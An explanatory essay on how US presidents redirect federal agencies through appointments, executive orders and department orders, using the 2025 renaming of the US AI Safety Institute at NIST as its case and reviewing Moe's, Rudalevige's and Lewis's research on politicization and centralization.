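# How presidents redirect federal agencies, and the conversion of the US AI Safety Institute

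## Who directs a federal agency in the United States

US presidents can change what a federal agency does without a new law from Congress. On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a new name and purpose for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tested advanced AI systems. Congress passed no law to authorize this, which raises the questions of how a cabinet secretary could make this change with a press release and how much of the institute's work changed afterwards.

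Who directs a federal agency depends partly on who holds its jobs and partly on the documents that set its purpose.

### The layers of an agency

The federal government employed 2,017,021 civilians in September 2026, according to *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, though some Defense Department data were incomplete. Nearly all of them are career officials, whom agencies hire on merit and who normally stay when administrations change. About 0.2 percent are political appointees, whom the administration chooses and who normally leave with it.

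The division goes back to 1883. Before then, as the political scientist David Lewis (2024) recounts, officials could and did hire and fire most lower-level staff based on connections or party loyalty. The first civil service law reserved only about a tenth of federal jobs for people who had passed an exam. By the end of Harry Truman's presidency, in 1953, the merit system covered close to 90 percent. The system makes hiring slow and firing slower, but it gives agencies staff who know the work and need not fear losing their jobs after an election. Appointees are not part of the merit system. Few rules restrict whom an administration may pick, and almost nothing protects appointees from removal, so they have a strong reason to do what the president wants.

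The president nominates and the Senate confirms the officials at the top of an agency: secretaries, under secretaries, ambassadors and most agency heads. Lewis lists 1,340 such positions. Other counts are nearer 1,200 because recent administrations have filled only slightly more than that number, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential appointments are hard to track* (2024). The Peace Corps, for example, has an advisory board with 15 Senate-confirmed seats, and no president has nominated anyone to it since 1992. Even important posts at this level are vacant 20 to 25 percent of the time, by estimates Lewis cites, because the president and the Senate must agree on a nominee.

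The next level down is the Senior Executive Service (SES), the corps of senior managers. Most members are career officials, but an administration may bring in its own people as "noncareer" members without Senate approval. By law, noncareer members may fill no more than 10 percent of SES positions across the government and 25 percent in any one agency. At the end of January 2026, 770 noncareer and 5,837 career members were serving, according to *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management. Noncareer members thus held 11.7 percent of the filled positions. Their share of filled positions can legally exceed 10 percent because the government-wide limit applies to all allocated positions, including those left empty when career executives leave. The number of career executives had fallen from 8,127 when Joe Biden's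 administration ended a year earlier.

Schedule C appointees are generally more junior. They work for the senior appointees as speechwriters, confidential assistants, policy advisers and chiefs of staff. OPM must approve each position, but Congress has set no limit on the total, which had reached 1,835 by the end of January 2026.

Noncareer executives and Schedule C staff together numbered 2,928 on 31 July 2026, the most in at least 40 years and nearly 400 above the previous high under Bill Clinton, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. They also left quickly. Nearly a quarter of those who joined in the first 18 months of Donald Trump's second term had already gone. The Commerce Department lost 57 of its appointees, or 32.4 percent, the highest share of any cabinet department. (A further 500 to 600 presidential appointees need no Senate vote, but most sit on boards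 and commissions or work in the White House, and they matter little inside an ordinary agency.)

Most appointees step down when a president leaves office, though the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes exceptions. Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defense secretary, stayed on at Barack Obama's request until 2011. Congress has also given some posts, mostly on regulatory boards, fixed terms or limits on removal, but in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down the removal limits at two agencies that were each led by one person.

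Since 2025 the line between career officials and appointees has become harder to draw. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order moving listed career positions into a new class, Schedule Policy/Career, as OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), told agency heads in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*. The order covered between 8,000 and 10,000 employees; Government Executive's *Trump signs order moving thousands of federal employees into Schedule F* (2026) gives both figures. A White House official told reporters that almost all of the positions were at or above the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. The people in these positions are still career officials, and agencies must generally fill the jobs by competitive standards, as the Congressional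 Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains. But these officials lose much of their protection against dismissal, including the right to appeal to an independent body.

Schedule G, which Trump created in July 2025, is a class of noncareer appointees who make or advocate policy and are expected to leave with the president. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the existing classes did not allow such appointments. Congress has not capped their number either, and the counts above exclude them. In October 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reported a good-government group's finding that the administration had begun hiring under Schedule G, although no regulation had established the category. OPM cited the executive order and its own guidance.

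The totals are good enough to show the scale and direction of change, but they are not exact. OPM's official list of senior positions had 10,540 entries in July 2025. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, compared the list with other public sources. GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026) reports that at least 130 Senate-confirmed positions were missing, including the director of the Peace Corps, and that some other positions appeared twice.

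### The layers at NIST

AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no regulatory role. The *Plum Book* (2024) lists NIST's appointees in the last year of the Biden administration. The Government Publishing Office printed this directory of senior federal positions every four years.

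The National Institute of Standards and Technology had eleven political appointees. One was Laurie Locascio, the Senate-confirmed under secretary who headed the agency. Of the other ten, two were noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service and eight were Schedule C staff. All ten worked in communications, public engagement, legislative and intergovernmental affairs, or external affairs. Going by their titles, none of them directed research.

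Having so few political appointees limits what a president can change by replacing personnel alone. Replacing all eleven would bring in a new head of agency and a new press office, but the same people would remain in the laboratories. To change the research, the new leaders would have to give the career staff different instructions, and how freely they can do that depends on where the old instructions came from.

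### What fixes an agency's purpose

Several documents, of very different legal weight, determine what an agency is for. Those nearer the top of the table bind those below.

| Document | Who issues it | Can a new administration change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | No |
| Appropriation | Congress, usually every year, in the same way | No, but it can propose changes in its budget request |
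| Executive order | The president | Yes, within the law |
| Department order | The secretary | Yes, within the law and the president's orders |
| Internal plan | The head of the agency or of a unit inside it | Yes, within all of the above |

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and in 1988 gave it its present name and wider duties, according to Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. Because NIST is established by statute, a secretary of commerce who wanted to change its name or drop one of its statutory duties would have to go back to Congress. By contrast, the secretary renamed the AI institute inside NIST by announcement.

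An appropriation is also a law, but it normally lasts a year and controls agencies through their funding. If a statute allows an agency to do something but Congress provides no funds for it, in practice the agency will not do it. Congress can also attach conditions to the funds. Departments therefore bring even modest changes to the committees that fund them. For example, the Department of Commerce's *DM FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) includes, among its organization charts, a proposal to combine two offices into a new Office of Intelligence and National Security Services.

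A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but a later president can undo it just as quickly. For example, Trump first ordered a version of the job class now called Schedule Policy/Career in October 2020, under the name Schedule F. The Biden administration rescinded it, and Trump brought it back in his second term. None of these steps required a vote in Congress. A purpose that exists only in an executive order is therefore safe for about as long as the president who signed it, or a successor who agrees with it, stays in office.

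Department orders and internal plans get far less attention than statutes, but they determine most of what an official does day to day. A statute might require an agency to advance measurement science. The secretary then decides which bureau handles AI, and the bureau's managers decide which systems to test this year and for what hazards. All of those later decisions can be reversed while the statute stays unchanged, so someone who reads only the statute could miss a complete change of direction. Secretaries also sometimes announce a new direction while managers continue the old plan under a new heading. A change in one document is therefore weak evidence that the others have changed, and even weaker evidence that the work has.

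Political scientists call it unilateral action when a president or a department head makes a change by order, without a new law. They can make the changes in the last three rows of the table this way, within legal limits that vary with the agency and the change. The jobs described earlier also differ in whether they require a law. Congress must create a Senate-confirmed position by law, as Lewis points out, but presidents have wide authority to add or remove appointees of the other kinds, or to leave a post to a career official. Congress can limit this by capping the number of these appointees or cutting the money for them.

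### Four terms

Research on how presidents use these powers relies on two words for what presidents do and two for what they want from officials.

Politicization means increasing the number or influence of political appointees in an agency, or choosing them for loyalty, to make the agency more responsive to the president. For example, presidents have converted the job of assistant secretary for administration, who runs a department's internal management, from a career position to an appointed one (Lewis 2011, *Presidential Appointments and Personnel*). These posts are few, but budgets, hiring and legal advice pass through a small number of such offices, and whoever controls them can delay or speed up a lot of other people's work.

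Centralization means moving decisions from departments and agencies to the White House and its staff. Presidents have centralized the choice of appointees in this way. Truman was the first president with a White House aide who worked only on personnel, John F. Kennedy had three, and Richard Nixon had nearly 30. The office that now does this work often has more than 100 people during a transition, and it has a say in even the most junior political posts. Some prominent secretaries bargain for the right to pick their own subordinates, but Lewis finds that the trend is toward White House control.

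If the White House personnel office picked a loyal campaign worker as a NIST press officer over the objections of NIST's director, it would both politicize the post and centralize the decision about who fills it. The two terms are still worth separating, because a president can do either without the other. The White House may take over a decision without replacing any officials in the agency, or a secretary may fill an agency with loyalists and keep making the decisions in the department.

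Neutral competence is expert work done equally well for whichever party governs. A NIST chemist shows it by using the same method to certify the purity of a reference sample under either party. The political scientist Terry Moe uses the term "responsive competence" for officials' ability and willingness to advance the president's own goals. An official with responsive competence has both the will and the skill, for example wanting the president's promised program to succeed and knowing the budget process well enough to get it running within a year.

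The same person can have both qualities, and many career officials would say they do, because they see carrying out the lawful policy of whoever wins the election as part of their job. Presidents have tended to doubt this. Moe argued that presidents have good reason to put responsiveness first, because voters hold them answerable for a whole government they only partly control.

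## Moe's theory of the politicized presidency

Terry Moe wrote "The Politicized Presidency", a chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *The New Direction in American Politics* (1985), to explain why presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Ronald Reagan had moved more decisions into the White House and placed more of their own people in the agencies. He argued that the pressures of the office lead presidents to do this, whatever their party or temperament.

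### Neustadt, Nathan and the Nixon problem

In the mid-1980s most research on the presidency still followed Richard Neustadt, a former member of Truman's staff whose book *Presidential Power* came out in 1960. According to *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999), Neustadt held that presidents have far too little formal power to meet the public's expectations, so strong leadership depends on a president's own skill, temperament and experience, and on using them to build a reputation. Scholars who accepted this tended to study how individual presidents bargained and persuaded within limits they could not change.

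Moe accepted Neustadt's premise that presidents lack the power to meet the expectations placed on them, but concluded that they can change the organization to reduce the need for persuasion, as well as trying to persuade people. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) argues that presidents bring about major change by recognizing opportunities that already exist, and rarely by persuading people. This argument challenges Neustadt's view but gives Moe's theory little support, because it concerns policy change in general rather than control of the agencies.

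Moe also argued against the view that politicization is a fault of particular presidents, especially Richard Nixon. The political scientist Richard Nathan had documented Nixon's methods in 1975, and both Nixon's and Reagan's in 1983. He called their approach the administrative presidency, meaning pursuing policy by controlling agencies instead of through legislation.

According to Lewis's *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009), which draws on Nathan and others, Nixon began conventionally. He announced that cabinet secretaries could choose their own subordinates, and he set up working groups to connect the departments with the White House. When the departments did not respond as he wished, he built a rival policy staff around himself. Brookings' *Cabinet Secretaries versus the White House Staff* recounts that his welfare reform, the Family Assistance Plan, came from a White House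 aide rather than the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. After the 1972 election he turned to personnel, replacing his appointees with loyalists, putting other loyalists deep inside the agencies, and adding new layers of appointees on top of existing offices.

Reagan used similar methods in the environmental and social welfare agencies. A 1978 civil service law gave him more freedom over senior appointments, and he also reorganized agencies, cut programs and filled ordinary vacancies. Lewis cites surveys by Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman, who found that top federal managers, including career officials, were more Republican and more conservative in 1986–87 than in 1970.

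These two cases cannot establish Moe's claim about the office. Nixon and Reagan were both Republicans who wanted to cut or redirect social programs that their career staff had spent years building, so their politics could explain everything they did. Moe needed an argument that would apply equally to a Democrat who liked the agencies.

### The argument

In Moe's theory, the public holds presidents responsible for the performance of the whole government. A president's re-election, standing with opinion leaders and place in history depend on whether they appear to be in charge of it. Moe and Howell point out that second-term presidents, who cannot run again, still want history to judge them strong leaders and have only a few years to earn that judgment.

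Presidents control much less than the public thinks, because Congress and the merit system limit their power over the agencies. Moe also doubted that career officials would readily follow a president's directions. Elaine Kamarck, who writes on American government, gives a later example. President Barack Obama assumed that the agency running Medicare could carry out his health care law, including a complicated set of websites, without much more capacity than it had. Kamarck quotes an aide who complained, six years into his presidency, that Obama was "nominally in charge of so much" that the White House seemed to exist to take the blame.

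The result is a mismatch between the government a president inherits and the one the president needs. Moe calls a good match "congruence" and argues that the less of it presidents see, the harder they will work to change what they inherited, using whatever resources they have. Galvin, in *Presidents as Agents of Change*, reduces the theory to three terms: the structures presidents inherit, the incentives that make them dissatisfied, and the resources they can use to close the gap.

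Presidents' resources determine which methods they choose. A president who wanted a better-run government might ask Congress to redesign the departments or rewrite their statutes, but Congress can refuse and usually has its own reasons to. Presidents can organize the White House staff largely as they like. They can also choose appointees, and Moe lists ways to make room for more of them, such as "manipulating civil service rules" and proposing minor reorganizations. Presidents rely on centralization and politicization because they can use them with relatively little help from anyone else, even if they are not the best ways to improve government.

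Moe's main illustration is the Bureau of the Budget, which became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1970. The bureau had a reputation for expert, nonpartisan work, and its mission of economy and efficiency frustrated presidents who wanted expensive new programs quickly. According to Wolf's summary of Moe's history in *Neutral and Responsive Competence* (1999), Roosevelt and Truman put up with the bureau because they had little choice, John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson often went around it to political advisers, and Nixon and Reagan took it over by placing partisans at the top. Moe contrasts the bureau with the White House Office, where everyone serves at the president's pleasure. He thinks presidents value competence but, as politicians, will give up some of it for a staff that responds to their political needs.

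Moe describes presidents' efforts as "halting, highly imperfect, and nowhere near sufficient", but the changes accumulate because each president inherits staff, precedents and job categories from earlier ones. The law that widened Reagan's choice of appointees, for instance, dated from Jimmy Carter's presidency. Moe argues that over several decades these small adjustments add up to a different kind of presidency, although nobody set out to design it.

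### What would count against it

If Moe is right, presidents of both parties should centralize and politicize, including those who promised not to. A president who handed decisions back to the departments and left them there would be a counterexample, and a series of such presidents from one party would suggest that ideology explains more than the office does. Presidents should also prefer the methods that require the least permission. If they put most of their effort into asking Congress to redesign departments, Moe would be wrong about why they choose their tools. Use of both strategies should also grow over the decades, so a long period without growth would count against his theory.

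The theory also needs evidence about expectations that does not come from presidents' behavior. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because centralization is both what the gap is meant to explain and the only evidence that the gap exists. The book *Presidential Expectations Gap* provides some of this evidence. It uses five original surveys and finds that the gap exists in public opinion, lowers presidents' approval ratings and reduces their chances of re-election. This supports the first step of the argument but leaves open whether presidents reorganize their staffs in response, since they might equally respond by giving more speeches.

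The evidence on party supports Moe's theory fairly well. After the Watergate scandal, Gerald Ford, Carter and Reagan each promised to return power to their cabinet secretaries. By then the White House staff had grown to more than 500 people, and Brookings finds that the three presidents were neither able nor willing to reverse the trend. Carter's case is the strongest evidence of the three because he was a Democrat with strong political reasons to differ from Nixon.

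Bill Clinton is an even better example, because he was a Democrat who could have dismantled the system of White House review of regulations that Reagan had established, but his administration kept it. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argues in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that Clinton went further and increasingly made the agencies' regulatory work an extension of his own political agenda. It is hard to explain this by hostility to the agencies, since Clinton had uses for them.

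Moe's theory fits Donald Trump's presidency less well. In *The Personalist Presidency*, the public administration scholar Don Moynihan describes a long, slow rise in the number of appointees, from about 3,000 in 1990 to about 4,000, followed by a break with earlier practice. In his view, the newer methods, which include purging career officials and threatening individual public servants, go beyond what the older terms cover and center on loyalty to one man. Moe's theory explains the slow rise well but the break less well, because Obama and Joe Biden also faced demanding publics and did not use these methods. The president's personality probably explains more here than Moe allowed. A defender of Moe could answer that resources had changed, for example because the Supreme Court had removed some limits on dismissals by the time Trump returned to office, but Biden had the benefit of those rulings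 too.

### Whether centralization keeps rising

Moe wrote that the institutional presidency was "destined to develop in a particular way". Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist, read this as a prediction that centralization would increase steadily, and noticed that almost nobody had tested it. The usual evidence was a comparison of earlier and later presidents. In 1954, Dwight Eisenhower sent Congress an expansion of Social Security that his department of health and welfare had written. In 1993, Clinton sent it a health care plan that White House aides had tightly controlled. Some 500 people took part, but many departmental staff did so as individuals rather than as representatives of their departments, and the White House did the technical analysis itself.

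Rudalevige (2002), in *Managing the President's Program*, showed how easily one could pick examples from the same two presidencies that suggest the opposite, that presidents had been decentralizing. In 1958, Eisenhower's science adviser drew up the plan for NASA inside the White House, and the Pentagon had very little time to comment. In 1995, Clinton's proposal to protect retirement accounts came from the Labor Department.

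To avoid relying on anecdotes, Rudalevige counted every legislative request in the published papers of presidents from 1949 to 1996. He found 2,796 messages to Congress containing 6,926 proposals. He drew a random sample of nearly 400 messages, stratified to cover every administration, and used archives and published histories to work out where each had originated. He placed each one on a scale from purely departmental work, through mixtures of department and White House staff, to purely White House work. He analyzed the results with ordered probit, a regression method for outcomes in ranked categories.

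Once he allowed for the circumstances of each proposal, he found little evidence that centralization had increased over time. The circumstances mattered a great deal, and the three strongest predictors were whether the policy was new, whether it cut across several departments and whether it would reorganize the government. Presidents also centralized more when they had more policy staff of their own. They centralized less when a proposal was technically complex or when they had expertise they trusted outside the White House, as tends to happen when their party controls Congress.

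Rudalevige explains the pattern with an idea from the economics of firms. A company makes a component or buys it, depending on which is cheaper and more reliable. Similarly, a president who needs information about what a policy would do and who would support it can get it from White House staff, a department or both. Departments know the subject better and already have people drafting legislation, while White House staff know the president's interests and have no others to protect. The better source varies by issue, and so does centralization, which is why he calls it "contingent centralization".

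Rudalevige's findings count heavily against Moe's prediction of a steady rise, at least for legislative proposals. Rudalevige held the size of the president's policy staff constant, so if the staff grew over the decades, this control could hide some of the trend Moe expected. But that would save only a weaker claim, that presidents with more staff use them more. The data also cover only what presidents asked Congress to do. Rudalevige says that other kinds of policymaking may have followed a different course, and Moe's argument should be strongest for orders to agencies, which need no bill. The findings still largely fit Moe's underlying idea, since Rudalevige's presidents also respond to the incentives and constraints of their office, though more selectively than Moe expected.

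### When one strategy replaces the other

One of Rudalevige's conditions implies that politicization can substitute for centralization. A president who has already politicized a department trusts its advice more, and so has less reason to do its work in the White House.

Suppose a president loses 10 points by leaving a policy to a department, because its officials will bend the policy toward their own views. If the White House writes the policy instead, the president loses 6 points in staff time and expertise, so the president centralizes. If loyal appointees in the department then reduce the first loss to 4 points, the president will do better to hand the work back.

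But departments still have to carry out most of what the White House writes. If hostile officials would destroy half the value of a policy during implementation, the White House gains less by writing it. Loyal appointees can prevent some of that loss, in which case politicization makes centralization more worthwhile. Nixon's history fits both patterns. He turned to loyal appointees after his White House staff had failed to give him the control he wanted, which looks like replacing one tool with another, but he also used them to make sure White House decisions took effect.

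Timing also complicates the choice, because presidents pick most senior appointees before they know what problems will come up but can decide issue by issue whether to centralize. A president who appoints a loyalist with little expertise may regret it two years later if a technical problem arises and no one in the department or the White House understands it.

Moe treated centralization and politicization as responses to the same pressure, but this does not explain when a president will prefer one or want both. *A theory of presidential centralization with politicization* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, uses formal methods to study them together, on the grounds that most earlier work had studied them informally or separately.

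### Presidents before Roosevelt

Moe dates presidents' drive for control to the growth of the bureaucracy and the rise in public expectations that followed Franklin Roosevelt. Galvin and Shogan (2004), in *Presidential Politicization and Centralization Across the Modern-Traditional Divide*, think it began about a century earlier. They examine three presidents who governed when the federal bureaucracy was small and the public asked much less of it.

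John Tyler is their most interesting case. He was vice president when William Henry Harrison died in 1841, a month after taking office, and the Constitution did not make clear whether he had become president or merely acquired the president's duties. Harrison's cabinet took the second view. Tyler swore the presidential oath anyway, and most of his critics reluctantly accepted that this settled the matter. He then took control of the cabinet from Harrison's men, gathered an informal circle of political advisers and used appointments to build support for himself, though he had no electoral mandate and both parties opposed him. His successor, James Polk, asserted control over the budget process as no president had before. Rutherford B. Hayes, who took office in 1877, attacked the patronage that party leaders depended on and put the presidency at the center of his party's organization.

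Galvin and Shogan conclude that the incentive comes from the Constitution, which gives presidents "the executive power" without defining it and so leaves each of them to establish how much authority they have. If so, the incentive would exist even without high public expectations, and Moe's first step would explain only why modern presidents feel it more strongly.

Three cases are limited evidence for this, as Galvin and Shogan partly acknowledge when they call the research part of a larger project. Hayes is also an awkward example, because breaking party bosses' hold over jobs may strengthen a president but is nearly the reverse of filling agencies with loyalists. Tyler is harder for Moe to dismiss, because he had modest policy ambitions and still behaved much as Moe expects a modern president to behave. Moe later moved some way toward this position. In a 1999 article mainly about how presidents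 act without Congress, he and Howell write that presidents have for the most part always sought power, and that the incentive grew stronger in the twentieth century.

Galvin's later article applies Moe's three terms to political parties. For most of the nineteenth century, state and local organizations dominated the parties, and a sitting president could not be sure of renomination. Presidents had good reason to dislike this structure, and in the 1880s and 1890s they began to escape it with the help of national campaigns and new forms of mass communication, leaving their successors in a stronger position. Galvin complains that most scholars who built on Moe used only half of his theory. They modeled how a president responds to a given set of constraints, then analyzed the next president as though nothing had changed.

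The neglected half of Moe's theory, that one president's changes shape what later presidents do, is difficult to test. A researcher has to show that a later president would otherwise have acted differently, which Galvin thinks requires detailed historical work. Schedule F, the job class that Trump revived in his second term, is a promising case to study because he returned to office with a tested design and a list of objections to prepare for.

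### Heclo and the value of neutral competence

The political scientist Hugh Heclo warned about the same developments for a decade before Moe wrote. His 1977 book *A Government of Strangers* argued that a growing number of appointees was filling the top of government with people who barely knew each other or their agencies. In Lewis's summary, Heclo and like-minded critics argued that appointees often arrive poorly prepared, leave soon, and find it hard to commit to long-term plans or work with other agencies. They also argued that career officials who have watched several sets of appointees come and go become cynical and slow to respond to the next.

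Moe did not deny that neutral competence has value. According to Wikisum's *The politicized presidency*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, he ended by asking readers to consider that a neutral bureaucracy would also bring a weak president. Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, and an election changes less than they were promised if officials can treat each new president as a temporary visitor.

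Much of this disagreement arises because Heclo was concerned with what makes government work well, while Moe was concerned with what presidents will do. Moe's predictions would stand even if Heclo were right about every harm of politicization, because a president who needs visible results within four years may accept harms that fall mostly on the public or on a successor. For the same reason, on Moe's view, advising presidents to respect neutral competence is unlikely to change much unless something also changes their incentives.

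Moe and Wolf disagree about whether presidents have to choose between neutral competence and responsiveness. Moe thought that an agency with strong neutral competence would tend to be unresponsive, and his chief evidence was the Bureau of the Budget. Wolf examined records and scholarship covering the bureau from 1939 to 1948 and found that it had served Roosevelt and Truman very well. Both presidents enlarged the bureau, gave it more authority and regularly asked its staff for advice on policy as well as administration. Wolf argues that they did this by choice and that the bureau's professionalism did not suffer.

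This evidence damages Moe's argument because he picked the example himself. It shows that a neutral staff can be responsive when its mission suits what the president wants done, as it did under Roosevelt and Truman, who both had an enormous government to organize. But it doesn't show that such an arrangement lasts, because the period Wolf studied ends in 1948, before the presidents who, in Moe's history, went around the bureau or took it over. The conflict between the two kinds of competence seems to vary with the agency and the president, which would make politicization less inevitable than Moe believed.

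### Explaining the drive without explaining success

Moe explains why presidents use these tools, without claiming that the tools work well. By Wolf's account, he accepted that the strategy had not been especially successful and had clear disadvantages, but a president with two imperfect tools and no better ones will still use them. The theory therefore gives no grounds to infer that an agency's work has changed, even after a president has done everything Moe would predict.

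These tools may not give presidents what they want. Rudalevige found that centralizing a proposal in the White House hurt its chances in Congress, after allowing for the size of the president's party, the president's popularity and several other influences. White House staff are less likely than a department to have consulted the committees whose votes they will need, so a president who centralizes gains control of the drafting but makes the proposal less likely to become law.

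Bednar (2025) argues more generally in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* that presidential power over policy requires both control and capacity. Control means that the president can set an agency's agenda and direct its staff, and capacity means that the agency has experienced people who know the subject and the procedures for making policy. Obama had trouble with the health care websites because of a lack of capacity, not because officials were resisting him. Lewis cites work by John Huber and Nolan McCarty suggesting that an agency can become harder to control as its capacity falls. A president who fills an agency with loyalists and drives out its experts could therefore end up with less influence over what it produces.

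Lewis also thinks patronage, giving jobs to campaign workers and party supporters, explains a good part of the increase in appointees that scholars have attributed to presidents' search for control. If he is right, a rising number of appointees is an unreliable measure of the drive for control that Moe described, and it matters which agencies the appointees go to.

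## Where presidents place political appointees, and why

David Lewis's book *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) tries to explain why presidents put many appointees in some agencies and leave others almost entirely to career staff. Lewis starts from the idea that appointees push an agency's decisions toward the president's policies but usually know less about the agency's work than the career officials they replace. That lack of knowledge matters to presidents because the public blames them when an agency fails.

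In a later summary of the book, Lewis writes that presidents should therefore add appointees in agencies whose views differ from their own and whose performance will suffer least. An agency's "views" are the policy leanings that come from its legal duties, its history and the politics of its staff. According to Lewis (2024), Democrats tend to target agencies with conservative missions, such as defense or law enforcement, and Republicans tend to target those that protect the environment or run social programs. Presidents of both parties tend to hold back from adding appointees where the work is highly technical or a failure would do great harm, and Lewis gives the Federal Reserve as an example.

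When the president's party controls Congress, Congress has less reason to limit the number of appointees. New appointees will move policy in a direction the majority likes, and some of the jobs will go to the majority's supporters. Lewis therefore expects the number of appointees to rise most under unified government.

### The trade-off in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, an agency's policies are 10 points away from the president's, and each added appointee moves them 1 point closer. The president's policy loss is the square of the remaining distance, so a large disagreement is much worse than a small one. The agency's competence starts at 100. Each appointee lowers it by 4 points if the work is routine and by 12 if it is technical, and each point of lost competence adds 1 point to the president's total loss.

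| Appointees added | Policy loss | Total loss, routine agency | Total loss, technical agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 49 | 61 | 85 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | **84** |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 85 |
| 7 | 9 | 37 | 93 |
| 8 | 4 | **36** | 100 |

In the routine agency, the president should stop at eight appointees. The eighth cuts the policy loss by 5 points and lowers competence by 4, while a ninth would cut the policy loss by only 3 points and lower competence by another 4. In the technical agency, the president should stop at four, because a fifth would cut the policy loss by 11 points but lower competence by 12. Eight appointees there would close most of the policy gap but leave the president no better off than with none.

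If the agency starts only 4 points away, the president should add two appointees when its work is routine and none when it is technical.

Patronage increases the number of appointees a president will want. If each job also repays a supporter, which the president values at 2 points, a ninth appointee in the distant routine agency becomes worthwhile, even though the agency then serves the president's policy goals slightly worse than it did with eight. Nobody can measure a president's losses in points, and different values would change the best number of appointees. But in this setup, that number never falls as policy distance grows or rises as the need for expertise grows.

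### Filling jobs and placing people

A new administration has to find qualified people for hundreds of senior posts. It also has to find jobs for thousands of people who worked on the campaign, gave money or have a friend in Congress. Lewis treats these as separate tasks, policy and patronage, and White House personnel offices have often divided the work this way. Under John F. Kennedy, one group of aides led by his brother handled supporters who needed jobs, while another under Sargent Shriver looked for talented outsiders to run the agencies. Bill Clinton's White House had an Office of Priority Placement for patronage, and George W. Bush gave that work to his Office of Political Affairs.

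Appointees from the policy stream should go mainly to agencies that disagree with the president, especially those important to the president's program. Appointees from the patronage stream should go mainly to friendly agencies, partly because many patronage job seekers are young and ambitious, with little experience outside their party and its allied groups. A former union employee and a former Chamber of Commerce employee look qualified for different agencies, and both want a job that will help them rise in their own party. Republican supporters therefore fit more easily into the Defense, Treasury and Commerce departments than into an environmental agency. Schedule C posts suit patronage best because they need no Senate vote, pay less and rarely involve managing anyone.

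In practice the streams mix, since a campaign worker may change policy and a cabinet post may repay a political debt. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher could attribute any increase in appointees at a hostile agency to policy and any increase at a friendly one to patronage. A fair test has to separate the kinds of appointee or look at their backgrounds.

### What the counts show

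Lewis counted Senate-confirmed officials, noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service and its predecessors, and Schedule C staff. His codebook, *Politicization Over Time Data* (2011), describes yearly figures for each bureau from 1988 to 2005, including its career executives and total workforce. He could use these figures to calculate both the number of appointees and their share of managers. The share matters because an agency that doubles in size may need more appointees to keep the same balance.

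The number of political appointees rose from fewer than 2,000 when Kennedy took office in 1961 to 3,435 in 1980, according to *Staffing Up*, a review of Lewis's book by the political scientist Hult. The share of managers who were appointees peaked in the same year. Both measures fell under Clinton and rose again under George W. Bush, especially in the departments of Commerce, Education and Labor. The government had about 3,200 appointees in 2004, according to Lewis's *Political Appointments and Federal Management Performance*. Other developed countries have between a few dozen and a few hundred.

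Most of the growth came before 1981, which fits poorly with Terry Moe's expectation that each president would build on the last. The number of appointees stayed at or below its level at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency for more than two decades. Moe could fairly reply that presidents still gained control over the same period by taking the choice of junior appointees away from cabinet secretaries.

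Totals also depend on which posts scholars count. Lewis notes that published figures for executive branch appointments range from about 500 to more than 6,000, because some scholars leave out advisory, part-time, White House or junior posts. Even the 1,141 Senate-confirmed positions of 2008 included 135 ambassadors and 186 US attorneys and marshals, who have little to do with controlling an agency in Washington.

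Hult reports that the number of appointees grows most when the presidency changes party, and that it is higher when one party controls both the White House and Congress. But the number is lower in the first weeks of a new presidency, because one team leaves before the next arrives. Hollibaugh and Rothenberg (2023), in *Agency control through the appointed hierarchy*, tracked the cabinet departments and a few other agencies each quarter from 1984 to 2017, using personnel records that BuzzFeed had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They found that the typical agency had about 19 fewer Schedule C staff and five fewer noncareer executives around a change of party. They also found that divided government usually keeps the numbers lower, even for posts that need no Senate vote. This may be because presidents are wary of provoking Congress.

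The share of managers who are appointees varies widely among agencies. According to Hult, it tended to be largest in the Labor, Education, and Housing and Urban Development departments and the Small Business Administration, and smallest in the Defense, Treasury and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA and the Social Security Administration. NASA's small share fits the prediction about technical work, as does Lewis's finding in *Where do Presidents Politicize?* that presidents are less likely to politicize agencies with complex or technical tasks. Bureaus within a department can also differ greatly. Commerce was one of the departments where Bush added the most appointees, yet two decades later NIST, one of its bureaus, had only eleven, none with a research title.

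The evidence on agencies' views is weaker. Lewis and a colleague asked 37 academics, journalists and think tank experts to classify 82 agencies as liberal, conservative or neither, and 23 replied. Between 2000 and 2004, as Bush replaced Clinton, the share of managers who were appointees rose three times as much in liberal agencies as in conservative ones. Lewis reads this as Bush seeking control of agencies that disagreed with him. He attributes the increase in conservative agencies, which was larger than in moderate ones, to patronage.

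The second inference is shaky. When Lewis looked at the average number of appointees instead of their share, moderate agencies gained 0.8 each and conservative ones 0.3, so the pattern that suggested patronage disappeared. Lewis warns that he had few cases and that the differences among the groups were not statistically distinguishable from zero. His breakdown by type of appointee is more persuasive. Senate-confirmed officials increased most in liberal agencies and declined in conservative ones, while Schedule C staff grew about equally in both.

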